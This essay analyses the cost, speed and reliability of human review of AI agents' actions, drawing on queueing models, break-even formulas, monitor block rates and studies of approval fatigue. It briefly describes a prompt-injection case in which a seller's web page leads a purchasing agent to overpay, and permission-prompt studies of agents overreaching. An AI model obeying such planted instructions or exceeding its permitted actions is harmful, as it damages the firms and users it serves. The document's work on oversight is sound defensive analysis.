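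If the Chinese figures are even roughly right, the world's labour force could not read every token that models process at the present volume, whatever the budget. It is less certain that there are too few people to read all the text that models write, and less certain still for the part of that text that records agents' actions.

The growth in agents' actions makes the shortage of reviewers much more serious for anyone who insists on full review. If actions double every 4.4 months, a firm that multiplies its review staff by ten can keep up for only about another 15 months. It could instead limit the number of actions or review only some of them. A random sample of 100,000 actions estimates how often agents misbehave about as well for a trillion actions as for a billion. At five minutes per action, reviewing that sample would keep about 64 people busy for a month. They would still miss nearly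 every individual bad action, so the firm would need another way to stop the ones it can't allow.

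## What a human review costs per action, and when it is worth paying

A firm that can find enough reviewers still has to decide which actions are worth reviewing. That depends on what a review costs, how often agents do something bad, how often a reviewer would catch it and how much harm it would do.

### The parts of the cost

The reviewer's time is the easiest part of the cost to calculate. It equals the reviewer's hourly pay, including benefits, multiplied by the length of the review. A thirty-second review at $60 an hour costs 50 cents. The table shows the same calculation for five kinds of review. All of its review times and hourly costs are assumptions, and the hourly costs are roughly at American levels.

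| What the person reviews | Reviewer | Time | Cost per hour | Cost of the reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reported social media post | Content moderator | 1 minute | $25 | $0.42 |
| An agent's command | Technician | 30 seconds | $60 | $0.50 |
| A mammogram, as a second reader | Radiologist | 2 minutes | $240 | $8.00 |
| A code change | Software developer | 15 minutes | $90 | $22.50 |
| A bank's money-laundering alert | Compliance analyst | 45 minutes | $50 | $37.50 |

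The most expensive review costs about 90 times as much as the cheapest, mainly because it takes much longer. The radiologist costs nearly five times as much per hour as the compliance analyst, but checking the mammogram still costs far less than checking the alert.

Prior approval also delays the agent's work. Suppose each hour of delay costs $20 because someone needs the result. The thirty-second check then adds 17 cents, but the action may first have to wait until the reviewer is free. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and actions that arrive at random, an action spends an average of 30 ÷ (1 − u) seconds waiting and being checked, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That is one minute if the reviewer is busy half the time, and five minutes at 90%.

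The firm could keep the queue short by leaving reviewers idle more often, but it pays them for the idle time too. With these numbers, pay and delay together come to $1.33 per action if the reviewer is busy half the time and $2.22 at 90%. The cheapest arrangement keeps the reviewer busy about 63% of the time and costs $1.24, two and a half times the original 50 cents. A large team sharing one queue would cost less per action, because someone is more likely to be free. Reviewing actions later avoids most of this cost, because the agent keeps working in the meantime.

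*Queue & AI* (2026) models this problem for people who check AI-written drafts. Time spent on one draft delays every other task in the queue, so a draft is worth reviewing only if its chance of containing an error is above a threshold that rises with congestion. Congestion also depends on how much people review, so the equations can have several solutions. In the more congested ones, people let riskier drafts through without review.

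Supervising reviewers and checking their work also adds about 15% to the cost of their time, if a supervisor who costs $90 an hour looks after fifteen reviewers and a second person repeats 5% of the reviews. Keeping the records that reviewers need costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be too expensive to be practical, and that even a bank willing to pay would find the data scattered among companies that don't share it.

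The calculations below use 50 cents per action, which leaves out delay and overhead and is therefore a low estimate for prior approval.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is bad, d the detection rate, H the harm a bad action does if nobody stops it, and c the cost per action. Without review, the expected harm is p × H. Review costs c and leaves an expected harm of p × (1 − d) × H, because the reviewer misses some bad actions. Review therefore pays when

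p × d × H > c

H should include harm to people outside the firm, even if the firm leaves it out of its accounts. For later review, H should include only harm that someone can still prevent or undo.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a more general rule for software that reads data from financial documents. If the software has read a field correctly with probability q, and an error costs L, accepting the field without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Review costs c and leaves a chance r that the field is wrong, so its expected loss is c + rL. Review is better when q < 1 − r − c/L. This matches the simpler rule if the reviewer only removes errors, but r can include errors that the reviewer introduces. For example, if the software gets one account number in 10,000 wrong and a tired clerk introduces an error in one in 5,000,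 review makes the records worse even if it is free.

Besides missing bad actions, human reviewers can block good ones. If they block one good action in 200, and each of these mistakes costs $10 in lost work, the cost per action rises by about 5 cents.

In August 2026, Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Suppose this is also the chance that an action is bad, and that reviewers catch half of the bad ones. Reviewing every action at 50 cents each is worth the money only if a bad action does more than $47,000 of harm on average. Deleting a customer database could easily cost that much, but most mistakes an agent makes in ordinary work would not.

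A detection rate of one half is plausible for people clicking through permission prompts. In an exploratory analysis in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants using three different permission systems approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, so they caught between 33% and 60%. The systems did not all show people the same actions, so these rates don't show which system works best. The harm needed to justify a 50-cent review is about $39,000 at a 60% detection rate and about $71,000 at 33%.

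The monitor's block rate is a much weaker part of the calculation. A blocked action does no harm, so the chance that matters for an extra human review is the chance that a bad action gets past the monitor. That chance equals

block rate × share of blocks that were right × (share of bad actions missed ÷ share of bad actions caught)

If only one block in ten was right and the monitor caught 20% of the bad actions, one action in 117,500 would be bad and get through. Review would then be worth paying for only if such an action did more than $117,500 of harm. If every block was right but the monitor caught just 5% of the bad actions, about one action in 2,500 would be bad and get through, and the threshold would be about $2,500. Anthropic's block rate is compatible with both. To choose between them, the company would need people to carefully check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed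 and a sample of those it blocked.

### Choosing the actions to review

Suppose a simple rule picks out actions that are 100 times as likely as average to be bad, such as commands that delete files or send data outside the company. If one in 47,000 actions is bad on average, then one in 470 of these is bad, and a $1 review is worth paying for if a bad action does more than $470 of harm.

Such a rule can pick out at most 1% of actions, because that 1% already includes every bad one. If it picks out 0.5%, it includes half of the bad actions, and reviewers who catch half of those stop a quarter of all bad actions. The remaining actions are then less likely than average to be bad, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if a bad action would do even more harm.

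Companies already use cheap checks to decide where to use expensive ones. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's output for breaches of policy, used to add 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor agents according to risk in the same way, and they distinguish an agent that summarises meeting notes from one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They complain that what gets monitored currently depends on engineering budgets.

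Reviewing fewer actions may also make each review more reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard program that scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person, who becomes less reliable as referrals increase. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of bad actions when checking 100 actions a day, but only 30% when checking 400. If ten bad actions are among the riskiest 100 and two more are among the next 300, the reviewer catches six on average by checking only the riskiest 100, but fewer than four by checking all 400. These numbers are invented, but they show that an extra review can have a downside besides its price, because it makes the reviewer less reliable on the others.

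Users seem to make a rough version of this calculation themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. At thirty seconds each, 300 prompts take two and a half hours. Users who turn the prompts off save that time but lose the check on the few commands that could destroy their work.

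A firm can also make each review cheaper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where every change an agent proposes arrives as a list of lines to add or remove, in a fixed format that software has already validated. The agent can't write to the live database or publish a page. The list reduces the time a reviewer needs, and the restrictions reduce the harm a missed mistake can do. The restrictions may also make some reviews unnecessary, since a lower H can take an action below the break-even point.

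### A billion reviews a month

Reviewing the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would cost $500 million at 50 cents per decision. On the same assumptions as before, reviewers would catch about 10,600 bad decisions, at a cost of about $47,000 per catch. If a rule picked out the riskiest 1% of decisions, reviewing only those would cost $5 million.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. Spending thirty seconds reviewing every decision would therefore take about 9% of revenue, which Anthropic could afford. Spending five minutes on each would cost $5 billion a month, over 90% of revenue. No firm could sustain that while also paying for staff and computing.

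Full review looks more affordable per agent. If the agents ran around the clock, they averaged one decision every 80 seconds. At that pace, reviewing each decision for thirty seconds would cost about $22 per agent-hour. That would be worth paying for an agent that does $90 of a developer's work in an hour, as long as the computing costs less than the remaining $68. The claim that full review would cost as much as the agents are worth could therefore be true of agents that tidy calendars and false of agents that write valuable software.

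Even where the agents would still make a profit, the firm might do better to spend the money elsewhere. If reviewing 1% of the actions would prevent most of the same harm, the other $495 million buys very little extra protection.

### When errors spread to later actions

The break-even rule treats each action separately, but one mistake by an agent can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that orders supplies for a manufacturer. A seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. If the orders were spread evenly and a person had checked one each week, the agent would have overpaid about ten times.

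Their model of the cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of one review, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread (p × H in the break-even rule). β measures how much worse that harm becomes as more of the other actions go unreviewed. If β is zero, errors don't spread, and the firm should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c. In this model, a reviewer catches every bad action.

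If β is positive, the cheapest choice may be to review only some actions. Setting the slope of T to zero gives

a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

The firm should review everything if this result is below zero and nothing if it is above one. The table uses β = 1.5, as in the book's examples, and a review cost of 50 cents.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action (h) | Cheapest share to review | Cost per action at that share | Cost with no review |
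|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.17 | 33% | $0.39 | $0.42 |
| $0.25 | 67% | $0.46 | $0.63 |
| $0.40 | 92% | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| $0.60 | 100% | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Two of the book's statements need correcting. It gives 0.78 as the best share to leave unreviewed when harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.67. The 0.78 figure is correct when harm is 0.3 of the review cost. Leaving 78% unreviewed instead of 67% raises the cost by less than 1%. The book also says that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when harm is below the review cost, but it is worthwhile once harm (h) falls to c ÷ (1 + 2β) or less, where c is the review cost. When β is 1.5, that threshold is a quarter of the review cost. The book's other worked example, which leaves 8% unreviewed when harm is 80% of the review cost, is correct.

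When the expected harm is 40 cents, a 50-cent review is never worth paying for under the simple rule, but under this model it is worth reviewing 92% of actions. The difference comes entirely from β. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated the model's parameters, and they call for measurements from a real deployment. The model also treats all actions alike, so it can't be used to choose which ones to review.

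There is some evidence that errors persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An AI model read each run and marked where the fault entered and where the failure became visible. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

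These results suggest that checking an agent's early decisions is more useful than checking its late ones, because an early correction can save the rest of the run, but they don't give a value for β. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so they can't show how often an early error does no lasting damage, and the AI model that marked the faults may have made mistakes.

Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest a ceiling on the total budget for controls, based on a 2002 result in information security. Gordon and Loeb found that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Their result depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the one before, which needn't be true of human review. Suppose every payment carries an expected loss of $15, and a $10 check catches 90% of the bad ones. Each check prevents $13.50 of expected loss, so the firm should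 check every payment, even though this costs two-thirds of the expected loss.

### How much review two similar agents need

How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy, because a firm can save money only if it can tell which results to check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *READY or Not* (2026), using 750 audits of patients' records. In one audit, the task was to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and a confidence level. Under the review policy, the hospital accepts a verdict if the stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician.

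Reliability under this policy is

share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × clinicians' success rate

Half the cases were used to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system passed only if there was good statistical evidence that its reliability was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, compared with only 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

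Sonnet 5's confidence predicted whether its verdicts were correct better than GPT-5.4's did. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. As a result, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that the policy accepted were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Assuming a clinician's review costs $20, the review cost per case is $5.92 with Sonnet 5 and $7.84 with GPT-5.4.

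Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, but no clinician actually reviewed them. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got only 68% right, while GPT-5.4 would need them to get about 81% right.

The exact shares of cases reviewed are also less meaningful than they look. Both systems overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 85.6% and 82.8%, partly because the thresholds had to be set for a reliability five points above it. Systems that output only a few confidence levels also leave few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but people had to review 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax-M3's, because the nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro output only five confidence levels and could pass only if people reviewed every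 case.

For a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it is weak evidence that high reliability requires nearly full review. With the five-point margin, the policy had to reach 90% on the first half of the cases, and the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time. More accurate reviewers would have made the target much easier to reach.

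### Why review takes a growing share of the cost

Chatrath and colleagues model the average cost of a case as the cost of running the agent, plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. Suppose running the agent costs $4 per case, a review costs $20, and people review 30% of cases. Review then costs an average of $6 per case, or 60% of the $10 total. If the cost of running the agent falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, the total falls only to $6.40, and review makes up 94% of it. Further cuts to the agent's cost could save at most another 40 cents per case.

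The same thing could happen to OpenAI's researchers, whose median use of agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. A full-time reviewer at $60 an hour costs $480 a day, a fifth as much. If the price of the same agent work fell by 90%, the reviewer would cost twice as much as the agents.

Cheaper agents also tend to do more work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a firm's capacity for review doesn't grow just because its agents produce more code changes. Wilmers and colleagues found that sales staff at Anthropic closed more deals and the company processed more contracts as the use of agents spread. If the number of cases in the example grows tenfold while the agent's price falls to a tenth, the firm spends the same on agents but ten times as much on review.

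Better agents could slow or reverse this. An agent that is more accurate, or whose confidence better predicts when it is right, needs fewer of its cases reviewed. In the example, cutting the share reviewed from 30% to 3% would reduce the cost of review from $6 to 60 cents. Whether review comes to dominate the cost therefore depends on whether the share of cases needing review falls faster than the price of running agents.

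*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a business case, based on assumed figures, in which agents take over about 24,700 pieces of work a year and save €1.69 million in human handling. In the central scenario, supervision costs about €338,000 and errors €101,000, which together offset 26% of that saving. The share is 11.5% in the optimistic scenario and 59% in the conservative one.

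Supervising the agents costs an average of nearly €14 for each task they take over. A person can do one of the simplest tasks for €15, so supervising it at the average rate would use up almost everything the agent saves. The most complex tasks cost €1,500 each when people do them, so a firm could spend far more than €14 supervising one and still save a lot of money.

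## Whether actions happen too fast for a person to check

Hiring more reviewers increases the number of actions a team can check per hour. It also shortens any time an action spends waiting for a free reviewer, but not the time the reviewer then takes to decide.

### Chains of approvals

Extra reviewers don't make checking faster when each action depends on the last one, as with a coding agent that waits for approval of every command. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check each one. If each action depends on the one before, the checks take about five and a half hours, however many reviewers there are. If the actions don't depend on each other, 100 reviewers can check them all in 200 seconds.

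Most jobs fall in between. If the 1,000 actions form fifty separate chains of twenty, fifty reviewers need 400 seconds, and adding more reviewers would not shorten that time.

When each step depends on the one before, a firm can sometimes let the agent run ahead on a copy of the files while reviewers check its work. Changes reach the real files only after the reviewers approve them. If a reviewer rejects step 40 when the agent has reached step 60, the firm discards steps 40 to 60. Several reviewers can check different steps at once because the later steps already exist, so hiring more reviewers can speed up the checking. The firm pays for the discarded work, and a reviewer who starts at step 500 may need to read some of the earlier steps.

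This doesn't work for steps with effects outside the copy. An agent that has to email a supplier and wait for the answer can't run ahead without sending the email.

### How much speed review takes away

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before and limits the total gain. The same arithmetic applies when an agent speeds up a job but people still review it:

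speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/s)

Here r is the share of the original working time that people spent on review, and s is how many times faster the agent does everything else.

Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, ten of them for review. If an agent does the other 90 hours of work fifty times faster, that work takes 1.8 hours and the whole job takes 11.8, which is about 8.5 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast agent could not make the job more than ten times faster if review still took ten hours. If people cut review to one hour, the job takes 2.8 hours, which is about 36 times faster than before.

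| How much faster the agent does the rest | Speed-up with ten hours of review | Speed-up with one hour of review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50 times | 8.5 | 36 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 92 |

The faster the agent, the more speed a firm gives up by keeping the ten hours of review. Cutting review to one hour roughly doubles the speed-up if the agent is ten times faster, and multiplies it by nine if the agent is a thousand times faster.

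Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, not how much a firm can produce by running many jobs at once. It also applies only if a reviewer is free as soon as the work is ready and the faster work needs no more review than the old work did.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, by Wilmers and colleagues, found that in interactive sessions, where an employee directs the agent, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for new instructions. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study combines employment records and logs of AI use with surveys, calendars, internal communications and 17 interviews.

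TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that waiting for the user takes up 80% of session time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead reports the figure as 80% of session delays, which would be a weaker finding. An agent would spend 80% of its session waiting if it worked for 45 seconds and then waited three minutes for its user. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median time that Claude Code works without a person stepping in is roughly 45 seconds, although the longest runs had passed 45 minutes by January 2026.

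If 80% of a session is waiting, an infinitely fast agent would shorten the session by only 20%, while halving the waits would shorten it by 40%. Not all of this waiting is for review. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* lists waits for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals, and an agent may also sit idle because its user is away.

Idle agents may not matter much either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Companies usually pay for the tokens an agent processes, so a waiting agent costs them little unless someone needs its result.

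Employees also direct several agents at once, so one agent often waits while its user deals with another. Running several at once is how interactive agents could work six times as many hours as their users by August 2026, despite the waiting. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in Anthropic's research organisations. Diario TI explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for people, but adds up the running time of every agent and subagent (an agent that another agent starts), leaving out waits of more than thirty minutes. The true ratio is lower if employees work longer than 40 hours or if shorter waits count as running time.

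The estimate that non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents write is also approximate because, as Hochstein explains, it starts from the average number of tokens per session. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, twenty hours of reading is about 286,000 words, or three fairly long novels a week. This is a problem of throughput, since a second person could read half of it, and the agents wouldn't have to wait if the reading happened afterwards.

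Anthropic develops the agents its employees use, so according to the study it isn't representative of most companies. Setting up, directing and supervising agents took up 22% of its employees' interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that ran short of capacity to review code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

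The number of code changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at about half, though some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

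Human review at the company grew a good deal, but more slowly than the output of code. If the percentages and the growth in volume share a baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

He and colleagues describe this as review demand exceeding review capacity, but the missing reviews would not have taken long. There were 44 changes per developer each month, and about 14 of them (32%) got no human review. At the fifteen minutes per change assumed earlier, reviewing those 14 would take each developer three and a half hours a month, about 2% of a full-time job. At an hour per change it would take 14 hours, which is a lot of time but still possible. The company could have kept its human reviews by accepting somewhat less new code.

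The company may not have lost much by dropping them. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, nor did other rough signs of trouble. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its developers' use of the tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

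Review has declined elsewhere too, though not evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, the same share as before agentic coding tools were in use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already below average at the start of that period, so agents can explain only part of the difference from the average.

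### Orders that no person can approve in time

A code change can usually wait a day for review, but many share orders can't be delayed by even a second. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its software was a conventional program, not an AI agent, but it sent orders without a person approving each one.

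The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 order against Knight. The firm had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new code started an old function that Knight no longer used, which kept sending orders after the exchanges had filled the customers' orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

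Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, but people had time to prevent the loss before trading began. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second check. On the morning of the trades, before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't act on them. Once trading began, Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The engineers first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this made matters worse because those servers then developed the same fault.

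The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of danger in 2010. Its market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automated checks on orders before they go out. The checks must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. People choose the limits, and the chief executive has to certify the controls every year. Knight's controls fell short, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

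Under the rule, people remain responsible but don't have to read the orders. A person decides how much the firm may lose before the system has to stop, and can take a week to decide. But a limit catches only what the person who set it thought to measure, so a foolish order will pass if it is small and normally priced.

### Making everyone wait

IEX, an American stock exchange, already sends everyone's incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. This stops the fastest traders from exploiting prices that the exchange hasn't updated yet. The delay is far too short for a person to review an order, since a person needs about 700 times as long just to react to a signal.

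*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a larger change, in which an exchange would collect orders and match them in an auction at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. That is still too short for a person to check an order. But an exchange could physically hold an auction every ten minutes, which would give firms time to have a person approve each order. Investors would have to wait longer to trade, and some would go to other exchanges unless a regulator made every exchange do the same.

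American stock exchanges stop trading in all shares for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. The pause gives people time to check whether something has gone wrong, without slowing normal trading. A company could do the same with its agents by making them stop and wait for a person after, say, an unusual number of deletions.

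A delay after an action helps only if someone can cancel the action. In 2012, buyers and sellers of American shares exchanged money and shares three business days after a trade. That gave Knight plenty of time to notice its mistake, but the trades were already binding, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled them in only six stocks. By contrast, British banks that have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can refuse to send a payment, and since October 2024 they have been allowed to hold it for up to 72 extra hours.

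Software companies can also release a change to a few computers first and wait for problems to appear. The security company CrowdStrike didn't do this with a faulty update in July 2024. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. If the update had gone to only 1% of customers for the first two hours, it would have crashed roughly 85,000. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, but the remaining customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

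### When the attacker sets the pace

No exchange or regulator can make an attacker wait. The Slammer worm of 2003, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, at first doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds, and it infected most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At that early rate, infections grew more than elevenfold in the thirty seconds a person might take to approve one defensive action.

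A defender in that position can let software act at once and have a person review the decision afterwards. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra harm if it is real and the firm waits for a person, and K the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × K

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, waiting to act on a real one costs $50,000, and disconnecting an office laptop unnecessarily costs $200. Acting immediately saves an average of $5,000 per alarm and wastes $180. If the machine is a hospital ventilator, a false alarm could kill someone, and a person should probably decide even though the attack may spread in the meantime. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how easily someone can undo the action. Reconnecting a laptop takes minutes, but if the software wipes the disk, reviewing the decision afterward is too late.

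Most defensive work is slower than this. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within a few weeks, and that fixing such flaws quickly enough is now harder than finding them. Attackers also set the deadline for these fixes, since they may find the same flaws. But a deadline of days leaves time for a person to check each fix, and twice as many reviewers could check roughly twice as many fixes.

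### Where speed is a limit

A fast computer worm leaves no time for a person to approve the steps that would stop it. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the defenders can't extend the deadline. Speed also limits human review at a single high-speed trading firm, but exchanges and regulators could remove that limit.

The waits at Anthropic and the missing reviews in He and colleagues' study are examples of review being expensive, not impossible. A firm that keeps ten hours of human review in a job that agents could finish in two gets its result about a day later. It may have good commercial reasons to skip the review, especially if a rival won't wait, but a person could still have done it.

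## Whether a reviewer would notice and understand a bad action

A reviewer who has time to check an action may still approve a bad one, either because they overlook the fault or because they see it and don't realise it is a fault. Rest can help reviewers notice faults, but it won't help them judge work they don't understand.

### Why people miss rare faults

Most of what psychologists know about how people miss rare things comes from experiments in which people search pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), twelve observers each looked for tools among other objects in 2,000 pictures. When 1% of the pictures contained a tool, about 20 per observer, they missed 30% of the tools. When half the pictures contained one, they missed 7%.

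Experienced professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a Boston hospital's screening service. They added only one or two a week, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When half the images they were reading showed cancer, the radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

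People who keep finding nothing tend to stop searching sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before reporting something, and their attention is drawn less to the features of things they seldom see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) discuss all three explanations. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The cause matters to a firm that wants to reduce misses, because a break might restore a reviewer's attention but would still leave the reviewer expecting the next action to be harmless.

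Agents' bad actions may be much rarer than the tools in Wolfe's pictures. Suppose one action in 47,000 is bad, as in the earlier cost calculation. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action for 130 hours a month would review 15,600 actions a month and see a bad one about once every three months. Bad actions also take many forms, and each form is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

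These numbers may not apply to agents, because working out what a command will do isn't much like spotting a knife in a bag. But if rarity also makes reviewers miss bad actions, even to a lesser degree, filtering would help them catch more as well as save money. The rule described earlier, which picks out actions 100 times as likely as average to be bad, would give the reviewer one bad action in every 470, or about one every four hours.

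*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones. At 50 cents per review, catching one bad action costs about $830. If the agent improves until only one action in 10,000 is bad, and reviewers then catch only 30%, catching one costs about $16,700. The firm is still safer, since 70 bad actions per million get through instead of 400. In this example, the reviewers' worse performance is mainly a reason to doubt that review is worth the money.

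### Approving one prompt after another

Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. That rate is weak evidence by itself that people click without reading, though it is often taken as proof, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were for harmless actions. The share of bad actions that users approve is more informative, and it was between 40% and 67% in the permission-policy experiment described earlier.

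Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. They point out that the person approving an agent's actions usually also wants the agent to finish a job. Every careful check delays the reviewer's own work. A firm could assign a separate reviewer, but that person would have to learn what the user wanted.

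Users who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Some of them had probably stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. Interruption rates don't show whether they caught more bad actions that way.

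### What 36 people missed in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check that the participant could see. In the other two, the code passed the check but contained a hidden fault. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

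Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The faults were not rare enough to explain these results, because the agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often their extra checks couldn't have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily show this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

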